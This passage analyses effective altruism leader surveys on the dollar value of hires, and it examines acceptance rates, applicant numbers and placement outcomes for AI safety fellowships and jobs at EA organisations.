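The leaders also chose up to six kinds of talent that they would need more of over the next five years. In 2018, 11 chose machine learning or technical AI expertise for their own organisation and 19 chose it for the movement. Only 7 chose government and policy experts for their own organisation, but 23 chose them for the movement. A policy graduate could not tell from these answers where to apply, because leaders saw the shortage mainly outside their own organisations. 80,000 Hours said it was unclear whether these experts should join governments, join existing policy groups or found new ones.

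Operations rose fastest, with the number of leaders who wanted more operations staff for their own organisation doubling from 10 in 2017 to 20 in 2018. Between the two surveys, 80,000 Hours had published the article by Todd and Duda that called operations one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, and 80,000 Hours saw the new answers as consistent with it. They may well have been, but leaders of EA organisations also read 80,000 Hours, so the survey was hardly an independent check. In 2019 operations lost more mentions than any other skill and fell to sixth place. Gertler thought the movement might have begun to fill the gap. Someone who started retraining in the summer of 2018 would have had about a year before the leaders' priorities changed.

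In 2018, only five leaders wanted more people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism for their own organisation, and none thought the movement as a whole needed more of them. 80,000 Hours suspected that skills scored low mostly because the movement already had plenty of people with them. Probably most 80,000 Hours readers had this enthusiasm and far fewer had experience managing a research team.

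### What the dollar figures were the price of

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and say how much financial compensation they would need to receive that day to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the following three years. The 2017 version differed slightly, asking leaders to imagine the person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" until three years later.

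80,000 Hours treated the two versions as the same question and called the answers very similar, but the questions may differ slightly. An employer who loses an established employee also loses the time spent finding and training them, which an employer whose recruit arrives three years late has not yet spent. This might explain part of the rise in the medians. But the average for a senior hire fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, according to the 2018 report, while the median tripled. With fewer than thirty answers a year and such a wide range, a few different respondents could have produced either change.

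Both versions concern someone the employer has already found and knows. The typical junior hires in 2018 included research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers, yet only six leaders wanted more web developers for their own organisation and none wanted more for the movement. These answers are consistent, because a charity can depend heavily on the developer who built its website and not need another.

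### From a past hire to a new search

Three days after releasing the 2018 results, 80,000 Hours published a follow-up, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), on the movement's forum. Commenters had asked why organisations that valued staff so highly hired so few people and turned away applicants who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied that leaders had given an *ex post* value, meaning the value of a hire after seeing how the person turned out. An employer deciding whether to recruit needs an *ex ante* value, which is what it can expect before it knows whom it will find. It still has to pay for the search and training, and it might choose badly.

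A director might give the median 2018 answer, $450,000, for a past junior hire and now be deciding whether to look for another. The organisation would also save the employee's salary if they left, so $450,000 is roughly what the employee is worth beyond their pay. The rest of this example is invented. A search has a 50% chance of finding someone equally good, a 30% chance of leading to a hire who does not work out and does $50,000 of damage, and a 20% chance of finding nobody. The search takes 150 hours of senior staff time and training a recruit takes another 200, and the organisation values each hour at $400.

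| | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A good hire | 50% × $450,000 | $225,000 |
| A hire who does not work out | 30% × $50,000 | −$15,000 |
| The search | 150 × $400 | −$60,000 |
| Training, if anyone is hired | 80% × 200 × $400 | −$64,000 |
| **Total** | | **$86,000** |

The search is worth $86,000, less than a fifth of the value of the past hire. If the three outcomes were equally likely, it would be worth only $20,000. The director could sensibly make a great effort to keep the current employee and still decide not to advertise.

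A commenter who had recruited for another employer pointed out that this matters even to someone who already has a job offer, because the employer has not yet trained them and does not know how they will turn out. 80,000 Hours had said that its figures were most relevant to people choosing between such an offer and earning to give. The 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote the question agreed that the figures were not quite right for this group, and guessed that an employer had paid about half the costs of hiring by the time it made an offer. In the example, a new recruit has a 62.5% chance of working out and still needs $80,000 of training, so the recruit is worth $182,500 to the employer at the time of the offer, about 41% of $450,000.

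Another 80,000 Hours staff member used a simple model to show how new hires could be valuable even though organisations hired few people. In the model, an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value, and one more hire would add $1 million of value. That is only a 10% improvement, so managers may have higher priorities than hiring, but the recruit would still achieve more in the job than by donating a normal salary.

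The commenter answered that the model left out what the managers would otherwise have done. If managers divide their time well, an extra hour spent on hiring does about as much good as an hour spent on anything else, so one more hire adds roughly nothing once the value of that time is subtracted. The staff member accepted the main point but doubted that the effort of hiring was the main reason for the high figures. The commenter then imagined managers who could have produced $950,000 of value by spending the same hours on other work. In that case the hire adds only $50,000 of value to the world, and the recruit has given up whatever they could have donated from another job.

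### Why 80,000 Hours asked about past hires

80,000 Hours had a sensible reason for asking the question this way. Leaders can say fairly reliably what they think of an employee today. If asked what they thought that employee was worth before hiring them, they would probably have drawn on what they had learned since, so their answer would only have looked like a forecast. They would also have struggled to value a typical future hire, because they could not tell how well their next search would go.

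But few readers faced the question with the more reliable answer. The author came to think the framing was "probably a mistake", because past and future hires differed in value much more than most readers realised.

The 2017 report had already warned that its figures overestimated the value of one more hire, because employers had vetted and trained their recent recruits. It also said that an employer would not pay much extra for someone only slightly better than the next candidate. The same passage told unsure readers that there was "huge value in finding out whether you might be a good fit". Readers looking for career advice were probably more likely to remember this encouragement than the warning about vetting.

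### When donations are worth little

A high price can also mean that money is worth little to the person naming it. 80,000 Hours returned to the figures in May 2019 in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, which suggested that some organisations could raise money whenever they wanted to expand. Such organisations would give up a large donation quite easily, since they had no great use for it or could get the same sum elsewhere. In principle, a leader could imagine passing the money on to a group that needed it more, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had thought of this.

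The 2017 answers on doubled funding suggest how much this could matter. Suppose a director who gives the median answers runs an organisation with ten staff and a budget of $1 million a year. Doubling its funding for three years would cost $3 million and, by the director's estimate, increase the good it does by 28%. If each extra dollar does equal good, $250,000 buys one-twelfth of that increase, or about 2.3%. So a director who values a junior employee at $250,000 thinks the employee contributes about 2.3% of what the organisation achieves. That is a modest claim about a junior employee, and the price looks enormous only because the director expects extra money to achieve so little.

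In 2018, 80,000 Hours also surveyed people at animal welfare and global poverty organisations, including several recommended charities. Six of them put a dollar value on recent hires, with a median of $37,500 for a junior employee and $275,000 for a senior one. The junior figure is one-twelfth of the main survey's. Nine people rated how short of talent their organisations were, averaging 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. That is equivalent to 2.6 on the main survey's scale of 0 to 4, close to its result of 2.8. Although six valuations are weak evidence, they suggest that organisations can feel similarly short of talent and still place very different dollar values on their hires.

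Some employers also disputed the ratings. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), a recruiter for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said they had no trouble finding junior staff and felt more constrained by money and management. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the poor, wrote that money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor". 80,000 Hours replied that potential recruits differed greatly in expected impact, and that Rethink Priorities should perhaps be pickier. The recruiter agreed that recruits differed greatly, but said they had still turned away a few people who would have been enormously valuable.

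The organisers did not invite Rethink Priorities to the 2019 forum, according to a comment on Gertler's report, *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*. They had chosen people who helped shape the movement's direction, and one organiser called the process relatively ad hoc. There is no sign that they meant to exclude employers with plenty of applicants, but the 2019 ratings leave out at least one employer that had publicly disagreed with the 2018 ratings.

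### Large differences between candidates

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours gave one explanation that is more favourable to its original message. Every employee takes up a manager's time, so small differences in what people produce can become large differences in their net value. In its example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and managing any of them would cost $100,000. Their net values would be $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the best candidate would produce 36% more than the second-best but have five times the net value.

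If real candidates differ like this, employers can be right both to value the people they chose very highly and to reject people who look nearly as good. But a high valuation is then rather discouraging for a typical reader, because it suggests that the employer valued something few applicants had.

The value of a new applicant also depends on what happens to the person they displace. A commenter on the 2018 results imagined a candidate who would add $500,000 a year to an organisation and a runner-up who would add $400,000. The organisation gains only $100,000 a year by hiring the better candidate, but the world gains nearly $500,000 if the runner-up finds another job where they do almost as much good. The commenter had once found that plausible, but now thought it more likely than not that the runner-up would be unemployed for a while or stay in an ordinary job and donate a much smaller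 amount, which would bring the gain much closer to $100,000. The 2018 survey question assumed that the employee could not work for "anyone", so the answers included everything the employee did and could not be used to distinguish between these cases.

### A price for AI safety researchers

The figures most relevant to AI safety came from a separate question in 2018, when 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a certain kind of person to the movement immediately. The 18 people who answered gave a median of $2.5 million for somebody able to get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median was $1.43 million for somebody able to join a strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI. The middle 80% of answers ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million for the technical researcher and from $190,000 to $10 million for the strategist.

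These people do not yet work for anyone, so the question avoids some of the trouble with asking about past hires. But it assumes that they can get the job, and most readers did not know whether they could. For a machine learning student with a 2% chance of becoming such a person, an expected value of $50,000 (2% of $2.5 million) would be a better starting point.

The question was also about someone who would otherwise not exist, so respondents were pricing a whole career. Their answers depended on what they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. 80,000 Hours noted that some may have imagined cuts to that year's grants for the same causes, and others slightly less spending on global health in thirty years. A respondent who thought the alternative grants were nearly useless would name a high price for almost anyone.

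### How much thought went into the answers

80,000 Hours believed that most people had spent only a couple of minutes estimating the value of a recent hire, and thought they might have remembered the previous year's results. Leaders might exaggerate the value of their own staff, or picture the damage of losing someone more vividly than the ways they would adapt. They might also understate the value of hires, because saying that hires matter much more than donations may put donors off.

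When the organisation published the 2018 survey, it hoped the answers would help people choose between a job and earning to give. In May 2019 it still took the figures as evidence that leaders thought their recent hires were very valuable, perhaps worth more than a six-figure donation every year. But it advised readers against relying on them in career decisions, because it thought mistakes were likely and did not know which of its explanations mattered most. It added that only 20 to 40 positions opened each year at the 20 or so organisations concerned.

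### Attempts at a better question

80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question that dealt with several of these problems. An employer imagines a genie that can either create a new applicant or give money to any organisations or people the employer names. The new applicant would be as much better than the next best candidate as the last hire *appeared* to be before starting work. The employer says what sum would make the two options equal. Employers answering this version would value a future recruit relative to the runner-up, and could direct the money to where it is most useful. 80,000 Hours had not yet tested the question.

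In a comment on the October 2018 follow-up, Behar suggested replacing the questions about imaginary trades with questions about how hard employers found it to fill posts and how their pay compared with what their staff could earn elsewhere. Those answers would be easier to check against the labour market. Unfilled posts and low pay together would suggest that employers should raise pay.

Some 2017 respondents had already explained why their organisations did not offer higher salaries. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10%, and would add about 30% to total costs because existing staff would need a rise too. Another wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought that enough people could eventually do the work and that the difficulty was training them and coming to trust them. All three might have called their organisations talent-constrained,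 but only the second clearly described a lack of people.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, asked a new version of the dollar question. It surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting mainly for leaders of organisations that build and support the movement. David Moss and Willem Sleegers published the results in January 2025 as the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*. Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and said how much money they would need as compensation if the post stayed empty. The average was $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one.

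In 2018 the averages for losing a recent hire had been $1.05 million and $7.4 million. That question was about losing an employee who then could not work for anyone for three years, while the new one was about failing to fill a post. The drop of three-quarters therefore does not show that talent became that much less scarce. Moss and Sleegers also asked about the gap between the first and second choice, which averaged $88,737 for a junior post.

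The new wording may not have removed hindsight either. A commenter in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'* (Ball, 2025), a discussion of the survey on the movement's forum, pointed out that respondents probably knew who their first choices had been and how well they had done, but would have a much vaguer idea of the people they had turned down.

In 2024, leaders placed the highest value on recruiting a new person to the movement who had the same potential as a typical hire. The average was about $2 million for a junior person and $7.3 million for a senior one. Moss and Sleegers inferred that a project with even a 10% chance of recruiting one such junior person might seem to justify a budget of $200,000. That calculation works only if the recruit adds to the number of people doing useful work. If a project attracts fifty newcomers and one of them gets a job that an equally good person already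 in the movement would have had, the project has not produced $2 million of value.

The 2024 leaders also said their organisations could use much more money. Moss and Sleegers asked how large a one-year grant each organisation could take before further spending became less than half as cost-effective as its current spending. The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million and an average of $7.84 million, which implies that only eleven organisations are in the total. Leaders in 2017 and 2018, by contrast, had rated funding as a fairly minor constraint. However, the 2024 forum's organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's public image and funding, and respondents lost nothing by naming a large sum.

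Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, which also covered how to divide spending between causes and the ideal growth of the movement. One wrote afterwards that it had felt "pretty rushed for such difficult questions". Another was especially wary of the monetary values and would have preferred to work them out in a group.

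## How many people compete for each AI safety job?

The few employers that have published their figures hire about 2% of applicants for advertised jobs. AI safety research fellowships, which offer a few months of paid work under a mentor, commonly accept 1% to 6%. These rates are per application, though, and many people apply to several places or try again after a rejection.

### Hiring rounds at EA organisations

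In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts and made hiring them one of its top priorities that year. It publicised the jobs through the 80,000 Hours podcast, emails to university departments and direct approaches to promising people. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three paid work tests (sample tasks done remotely), an interview and, in most cases, a three-month in-person trial.

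Muehlhauser wrote in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims. The organisation invited 17 people to a trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of those 12, plus one applicant who skipped the trial because they had done so well on the work tests.

Muehlhauser did not give the total number of applicants, so the overall acceptance rate is unknown. But Open Philanthropy hired fewer than one in twenty of the people with very strong résumés, and at most five of the 58 who did best on the work tests. Two-thirds of those in the trial did not get a job. These were jobs at an EA organisation rather than AI safety jobs, and nearly every trialist did a large project evaluating Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme.

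The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published fuller counts in 2022, covering 12 vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022. Seven were full hiring rounds for jobs such as product manager and events generalist. On average, 54 people applied to each of these, 26 got past the initial screening, and one got the job. The other five were "expressions of interest" for jobs that CEA might want to fill later. These drew 53 applications on average, and none led directly to a hire.

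CEA first reported that it had hired 2.4% of applicants in the full rounds. A commenter calculated 1.85%, because CEA had left out a round in which it hired nobody, and CEA accepted the correction. The difference between the two rates implies that about 80 people applied in that round, well above the average for the others. So having many applicants did not guarantee that CEA would find someone it wanted to hire.

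Some later rounds were larger. In the 2025 discussion *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'*, an 80,000 Hours staff member said that five hiring rounds they had run there drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. They thought a recent round for career advisers had drawn about 500, but weren't sure. They did not say how many people 80,000 Hours hired. If each of the five smaller rounds led to one hire, an applicant's chance would have been about 0.9%.

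Ball, who started the discussion, had applied for about 25 roles across several causes that year. She said most had 300 to 400 applicants, and that one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200.

### Fellowships and jobs in AI safety

In AI safety research, much of the competition now takes place before anyone advertises a permanent job. Weronika Żurek (2026) wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that fellowships seem to be the default way for researchers to enter the field. One of the best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a 12-week training programme based in Berkeley and London. It gives fellows a stipend, housing and a mentor, but no job at the end.

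According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a language model to screen out the 212 who clearly fell below a minimum standard and to help score the rest. It then let 804 of them apply to particular mentors, who invited 519 to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants and 15.7% of those who could apply to mentors.

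The scoring stage removed more people than any other. For empirical research, which attracted the most applicants, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was in an area distant from the mentors' work. This would reduce the total of someone who scored 80 out of 100 on everything to 64. An experienced scientist from another discipline could therefore lose to a less accomplished applicant who had worked on something close to AI safety.

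Success rates also differed by research area. About 6.4% of applicants who expressed interest in empirical work received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Applicants could choose several areas, so some of them received their offer for work in a different area.

Applications to MATS have grown unevenly. Its last five main cohorts drew 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (the last figure includes seven duplicates). For the summer 2025 cohort, which drew 1,454, MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that there were 98 fellows, or 6.7% of applicants, and that 115 researchers applied to be mentors, about twice as many as the 57 who took part. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, once gave its acceptance rate as about 15%, so getting in has apparently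 become much harder.

Many other fellowships are even harder to get into. Pivotal's research fellowship had an acceptance rate of 3.5%, and its *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* described rates between 1% and 5% as common. Żurek found that many programmes accepted less than 3% of applicants. Many also took fewer people than they had room for, so a shortage of places cannot fully explain the low rates.

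Anthropic's fellowship has expanded quickly. The company planned a pilot with 10 to 15 places, and by autumn 2026 it reported that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025. Its announcement of new places for January 2027 did not include how many people had applied.

Figures for permanent jobs in AI safety are harder to find. Kidd said that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations roles, so a job running the programme may be harder to get than a place on it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on 25 interviews with people trying to enter the field and people who recruit for it, reported that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post.

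| Post or place | Date | Applications | Hires or places | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | | | | | |
| Open Philanthropy, research analysts | 2018 | Total not given; over 100 very strong résumés | 5 | Under 5% of those with very strong résumés | Muehlhauser |
| CEA, seven full rounds | 2021–22 | 54 per round | 7 in all | 1.9% | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 80,000 Hours, five rounds | Reported 2025 | 91 to 137 per round | Not given | Unknown | *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’* |
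| MATS, operations | Undated | Not given | Not given | About 2% | Kidd |
| Unnamed AI safety organisation, special projects | 2026 | 670 | One post | 0.15% if filled | *New talent is coming to AI safety* |
| **Fellowships** | | | | | |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% | MATS |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | MATS |
| Pivotal | Undated | Not given | Not given | About 3.5% | Pivotal |
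| Anthropic Fellows | 2025–26 | Not given | Over 200 | Unknown | Anthropic |

The table doesn't cover jobs at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or permanent safety jobs at AI companies. Applicants' success rates for these jobs could be quite different, since they require different skills and often pay more.

### Applications and people

The success rate per application can be much lower than the share of people who eventually find a job. Suppose that 1,000 people want to work in a field with 20 vacancies. If each person applies for one job, every employer receives 50 applications and hires 2% of its applicants. If everyone applies for all 20 jobs, every employer receives 1,000 applications and hires 0.1%. Employers in the second case would report twenty times as much competition, although 20 of the 1,000 people find work in both cases.

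Figures from SPAR, a programme that matches applicants with research mentors, show this effect. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of the people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If someone applied to eight projects with an equal and independent chance at each, a 33% chance of at least one acceptance would mean about a 5% chance per project. A mentor looking at one project's applications would see roughly the competition that MATS reports, even though a third of these applicants got a place somewhere.

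People who applied to more SPAR projects may also have been more committed or better prepared, so sending eight applications would not necessarily raise a weaker applicant's chance to 33%.

Repeat applications have a similar effect over time. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. MATS's last five main cohorts received about 7,000 applications in total, but the number of different people must be considerably smaller. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* reports that 556 people sent 631 applications to a 2023 research fellowship that covered AI and other global risks. The numbers differ because some people applied under more than one heading.

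Żurek expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026. If programmes accepted 4% of applications on average, they would need 50,000 applications to fill 2,000 places. If each applicant sent five applications and nobody took two places, there would be 10,000 applicants, and one in five would get in even though programmes rejected 96% of applications. The 4% rate and the five applications per person are assumptions.

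### How many of the applicants are serious?

Some applications take almost no effort. When Ball mentioned the job with more than 1,200 applicants, a commenter replied that over 800 of the applications were surely nonsense or nearly so, because people use automated tools and paste the same text into every form. The commenter was guessing, but *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports similar complaints from recruiters about résumés that matched the advertisement too closely to be believable and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed.

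If 800 of 1,200 applications for a single post are worthless, a serious applicant's chance rises from one in 1,200 to one in 400, which is still low.

MATS's figures suggest that poor applications are a much smaller problem for some programmes. Its first screen, meant to remove people who clearly fell short, rejected less than 10% of applicants. Excluding them raises the acceptance rate only from 5.7% to 6.3%. People might be less likely to apply casually to a research fellowship than to a general office job, but the screen may also have been lenient enough to let some weak applications through.

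CEA's numbers fall in between. It warned that its totals included incomplete forms, applications full of spelling mistakes and people who seemed unfamiliar with effective altruism. About half of the applicants in its full rounds did not pass the initial screening. In the rounds that ended with a hire, CEA hired 4.7% of the people who passed it and 9.5% of those who reached the next stage. So a plausible candidate had about a 1 in 20 chance of being hired, roughly twice the average applicant's chance.

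Employers and outside observers also disagree about how many good applicants there are. One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked immediately qualified for the next stage. Żurek, relying on anecdotes, wrote that many jobs for generalists, such as operations staff, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

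These accounts may describe different stages of the same process. The hiring manager was judging who should advance, while Żurek was writing about who eventually meets the employer's standard. Other recruiters told the interviewers that some people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The trials may also be poor at identifying good workers, which we can't determine from the number of applicants.

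Some figures on how often employers fail to fill a post exist for animal advocacy. In the discussion Ball started, a representative of a careers organisation for that field said it had published 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had to readvertise 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If animal charities receive hundreds of applications for such jobs, as Ball's experience suggests, then an employer can attract many applicants and still fail to fill a post. However, the organisation's definition of a high-impact job included the skills it already considered scarce, which partly explains the difference between the two rates.

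### Hires outside open rounds

Employers also fill some jobs without an open round. In early 2019, Open Philanthropy was recruiting research analysts again, but it had not advertised the round publicly and was not taking new applications, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Anyone hired that way would not appear in the figures for open rounds. The published rates therefore understate the chances of people whom employers already knew, and everyone else had fewer jobs to apply for.

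Contacts also made a difference in the 2018 open round. Muehlhauser reported that 90% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come from approaches to strangers. He thought three of the five people hired might not have applied without personal encouragement. He did not give the same figures for all applicants, so his report doesn't show how much a connection improved someone's chances. But an average success rate could be a very poor guide for a reader with no contacts in the field.

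The number of applications also depends on where an employer advertises. CEA received 52 applications for a product manager job in early 2021. When it next advertised for a product manager, it also used some job boards outside the movement, and 113 people applied. A CEA staff member said its standard had barely changed, and that the person hired in the earlier round would have been a top candidate in the later one. With one hire from each round, CEA would seem to have become about twice as selective just because more people saw the advertisement.

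In the discussion with Ball, an 80,000 Hours staff member pointed out that its job board listed 715 jobs, while perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of the movement, so hundreds of members could not be competing for every job. Ball answered that she had meant applicants of all kinds. Even if every member were looking for work, there would be 7 to 14 members per listed job. That is far fewer than the number of applicants she reported, so outsiders or people applying for many jobs must account for much of the competition.

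### Is this unusual?

Ordinary employers reject most applicants as well. CEA compared its 2021 search for a product manager with data from Ashby, a recruiting platform, on similar jobs at technology companies. Of CEA's 52 applicants, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had a later interview, two did a work trial and one got the job. CEA hired 2% of its applicants, while the companies hired 4%. Among people who reached the later interviews, CEA hired one in seven and the companies one in five. CEA concluded that it might be slightly more selective than the companies.

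The commenter who had corrected CEA's hiring rate disagreed, arguing that job offers were a better measure than hires. About half of the people offered jobs at the technology companies turned them down, while everyone offered a job at CEA accepted. The companies had made offers to 8% or 9% of applicants, and CEA to 2%. The companies were also growing fast and were probably harder to get into than a typical employer. CEA's staff replied that their applicants were probably less experienced than the companies'. They removed a sentence from their summary saying the chance of an offer was similar to the industry average.

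The commenter was right to use offers, because someone who turns down a job has still beaten the competition for it. By that measure, CEA was about four times as selective. But this estimate comes from a single search that led to one hire, and the later product manager round shows that advertising more widely could easily double the difference. Jobs at CEA were probably harder to get than similar jobs at technology companies, but these figures give only a rough idea of how much harder.

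A success rate of 1% or 2% per application may not be unusual. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter told Ball that people outside the movement often have to send more than 100 applications to find a job. This was an impression, not a statistic, but it would imply a similar success rate.

The number of alternatives may matter more. Kidd observed that people rejected by Harvard or Google can usually turn to other leading universities or technology companies, then to less prestigious ones, but he doubted that AI safety offered the same range of options. If each application has a 2% chance of success, someone who can apply for 200 suitable jobs has a 98% chance of getting at least one offer, compared with 33% for someone who can apply for only 20. This assumes that the outcomes are independent. In practice, employers may all reject someone for the same reason, especially in a small field where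 they look for similar things.

### From a fellowship to a job

The MATS fellowship reports that 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Żurek cites an earlier MATS figure of 80% for pre-2025 participants, 10% of whom had founded an AI safety organisation.

Other programmes may have similar results. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed more than 600 former fellows from several programmes, and Żurek took a figure of around 80% from it. Żurek thought the true share across fellowships was unlikely to be much higher and might be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

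MATS's 2025 survey of former fellows shows how uncertain such figures can be. It received 123 responses, 106 of which were included in a table of results by cohort. The table's totals imply that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary puts the share at between 50% and somewhat over 80%, depending on the cohort. MATS warned that successful and engaged people were more likely to respond, so even a consistent figure would probably be too high for fellows in general.

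Some people who work in the field after a fellowship are still in temporary positions. MATS expected about three-quarters of its summer 2026 fellows to continue with a funded extension of six to 12 months. If MATS counts people on extensions in its 75% figure for those working in AI safety, that figure includes some who have yet to find a permanent job.

The Anthropic programme leads more directly to employment. Anthropic reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that many others had gone on to safety work elsewhere, though it gave no number for the second group. If the 35% applied to all of the first 200 fellows, Anthropic would have hired about 70 of them. These are permanent AI safety jobs, and the fellowship may have served as a long trial for them.

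If a MATS applicant has a 5.7% chance of an offer and fellows have a 75% chance of later working in AI safety, the applicant's chance of entering the field this way is about 4.3%. That is higher than the 2% success rate for the operations jobs at MATS, although the jobs differ and the fellowship takes longer. The estimate assumes that recent fellows will do as well as earlier ones, who competed with fewer fellows for jobs.

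The placement rates do not show how much the fellowships helped, because programmes choose people who were already among the strongest applicants, some of whom would have found jobs anyway. Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience of AI safety research. The best test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. A 75% placement rate would suggest a much smaller benefit if 60% of those who missed out also found work in the field than if 20% did. Kidd has considered the case for choosing one cohort's applicants by lottery, but noted that results would take six to 18 months.

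### How large is the field?

The number of jobs depends on how many people the field employs and how quickly it grows. Żurek could not find a reliable headcount for 2026 and considered Todd's 2023 estimate the latest good one. Kidd put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, while a commenter on the movement's forum guessed in 2018 that it might have only about 50. The last two estimates probably count different kinds of workers, but if they are even roughly comparable, AI safety is now many times larger than when 80,000 Hours first called it short of talent.

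Żurek estimates that the technical fellowships alone produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates a year, at least half the size of the whole field. If 75% of them found AI safety jobs, employers would have to hire 1,500 to 1,875 people in a single year. Assuming nobody left or joined by another route, the field would grow by 38% to 47% if it started with 4,000 people, or by 75% to 94% if it started with 2,000.

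Growth on that scale is possible, given how fast funding has increased, but it would be much faster than most organisations could comfortably manage. There are also fewer newcomers than fellowship places, because many people complete more than one fellowship. Clay found 13 people who had completed both MATS and SPAR, and another 13 who had completed both ERA and the fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Some graduates also return to university or to jobs they already had. If the number of fellows keeps growing faster than the number of jobs, placement rates will probably fall below those of the past few years.

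An occupation can grow rapidly and still have very few vacancies. Żurek cited an estimate of only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, whom Muehlhauser described as the field's main bottleneck. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, increased its grantmakers from four to ten within a year, which is 150% growth but only six more jobs.

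## What did rejected applicants say happened to them?

The best-known account is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted on the movement's forum in February 2019 under the name "EA applicant". The writer had applied for 20 positions in 12 months without getting an offer. They estimated that the applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and guessed that the total would roughly double if they counted looking for vacancies, choosing between them and researching visas. Employers paid them for some of the work on four of the 20 applications.

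The writer had strong credentials. They had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They also knew several people in the top 5% of a competitive course who had applied for at least five positions in the movement and got none.

Employers rejected the writer outright 15 times. Five of those rejections came at what was, or seemed to be, the final stage, including two after an in-person trial or a two-day work trial. After the late-stage rejections, employers usually said that the writer had been good enough to hire but that someone else was better. The writer declined to do the last test for two other jobs and gave up on a third because of visa problems. One employer decided not to hire anyone, and another never replied.

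The table groups the 20 applications by type of work, using the hours in the writer's own list. The grouping is approximate.

| Type of position | Applications | Hours | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research management, operations and executive support | 8 | 114 | Final stage, four times |
| Grantmaking, advice to donors and community work | 5 | 62 | Final interview, once |
| Biosecurity and nuclear risk | 4 | 54 | Interview |
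| Other research | 3 | 68 | Invitation to a final trial |
| **Total** | **20** | **298** | |

Only two of the positions were clearly about AI, and both were in management: project manager for an AI governance research group, and chief operating officer at Ought, an AI research nonprofit. None was a technical AI safety research job, although a research scholars programme at FHI might have led to work on AI. So the post is good evidence about competition for generalist jobs at EA organisations, but weak evidence about a machine learning researcher's chances of being hired.

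### Why the rejections came as a shock

The writer imagined a speech that summed up the message they felt they were getting from the movement. In it, the movement said that their old ideas about doing good, such as working for Doctors Without Borders, probably weren't that great, and that the long-term future mattered most and didn't need their money but badly needed people. Twenty applications later, the movement added, "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The writer stressed that nobody had said this and that it was a very inaccurate picture.

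In a later comment, the writer said they had kept applying because they believed EA organisations were "really talent-starved and needed me", and that getting hired would be easy. They called this belief "quite crucial". They had not thought most of these jobs were clearly better than their alternatives, which were biosecurity work almost anywhere or a master's degree in machine learning. They said that with a realistic idea of the odds, they would have applied for a few of the jobs while looking into biosecurity. Instead they applied for the vacancies they kept hearing about. 80,000 Hours emailed them about jobs in the movement, but never about one in biosecurity.

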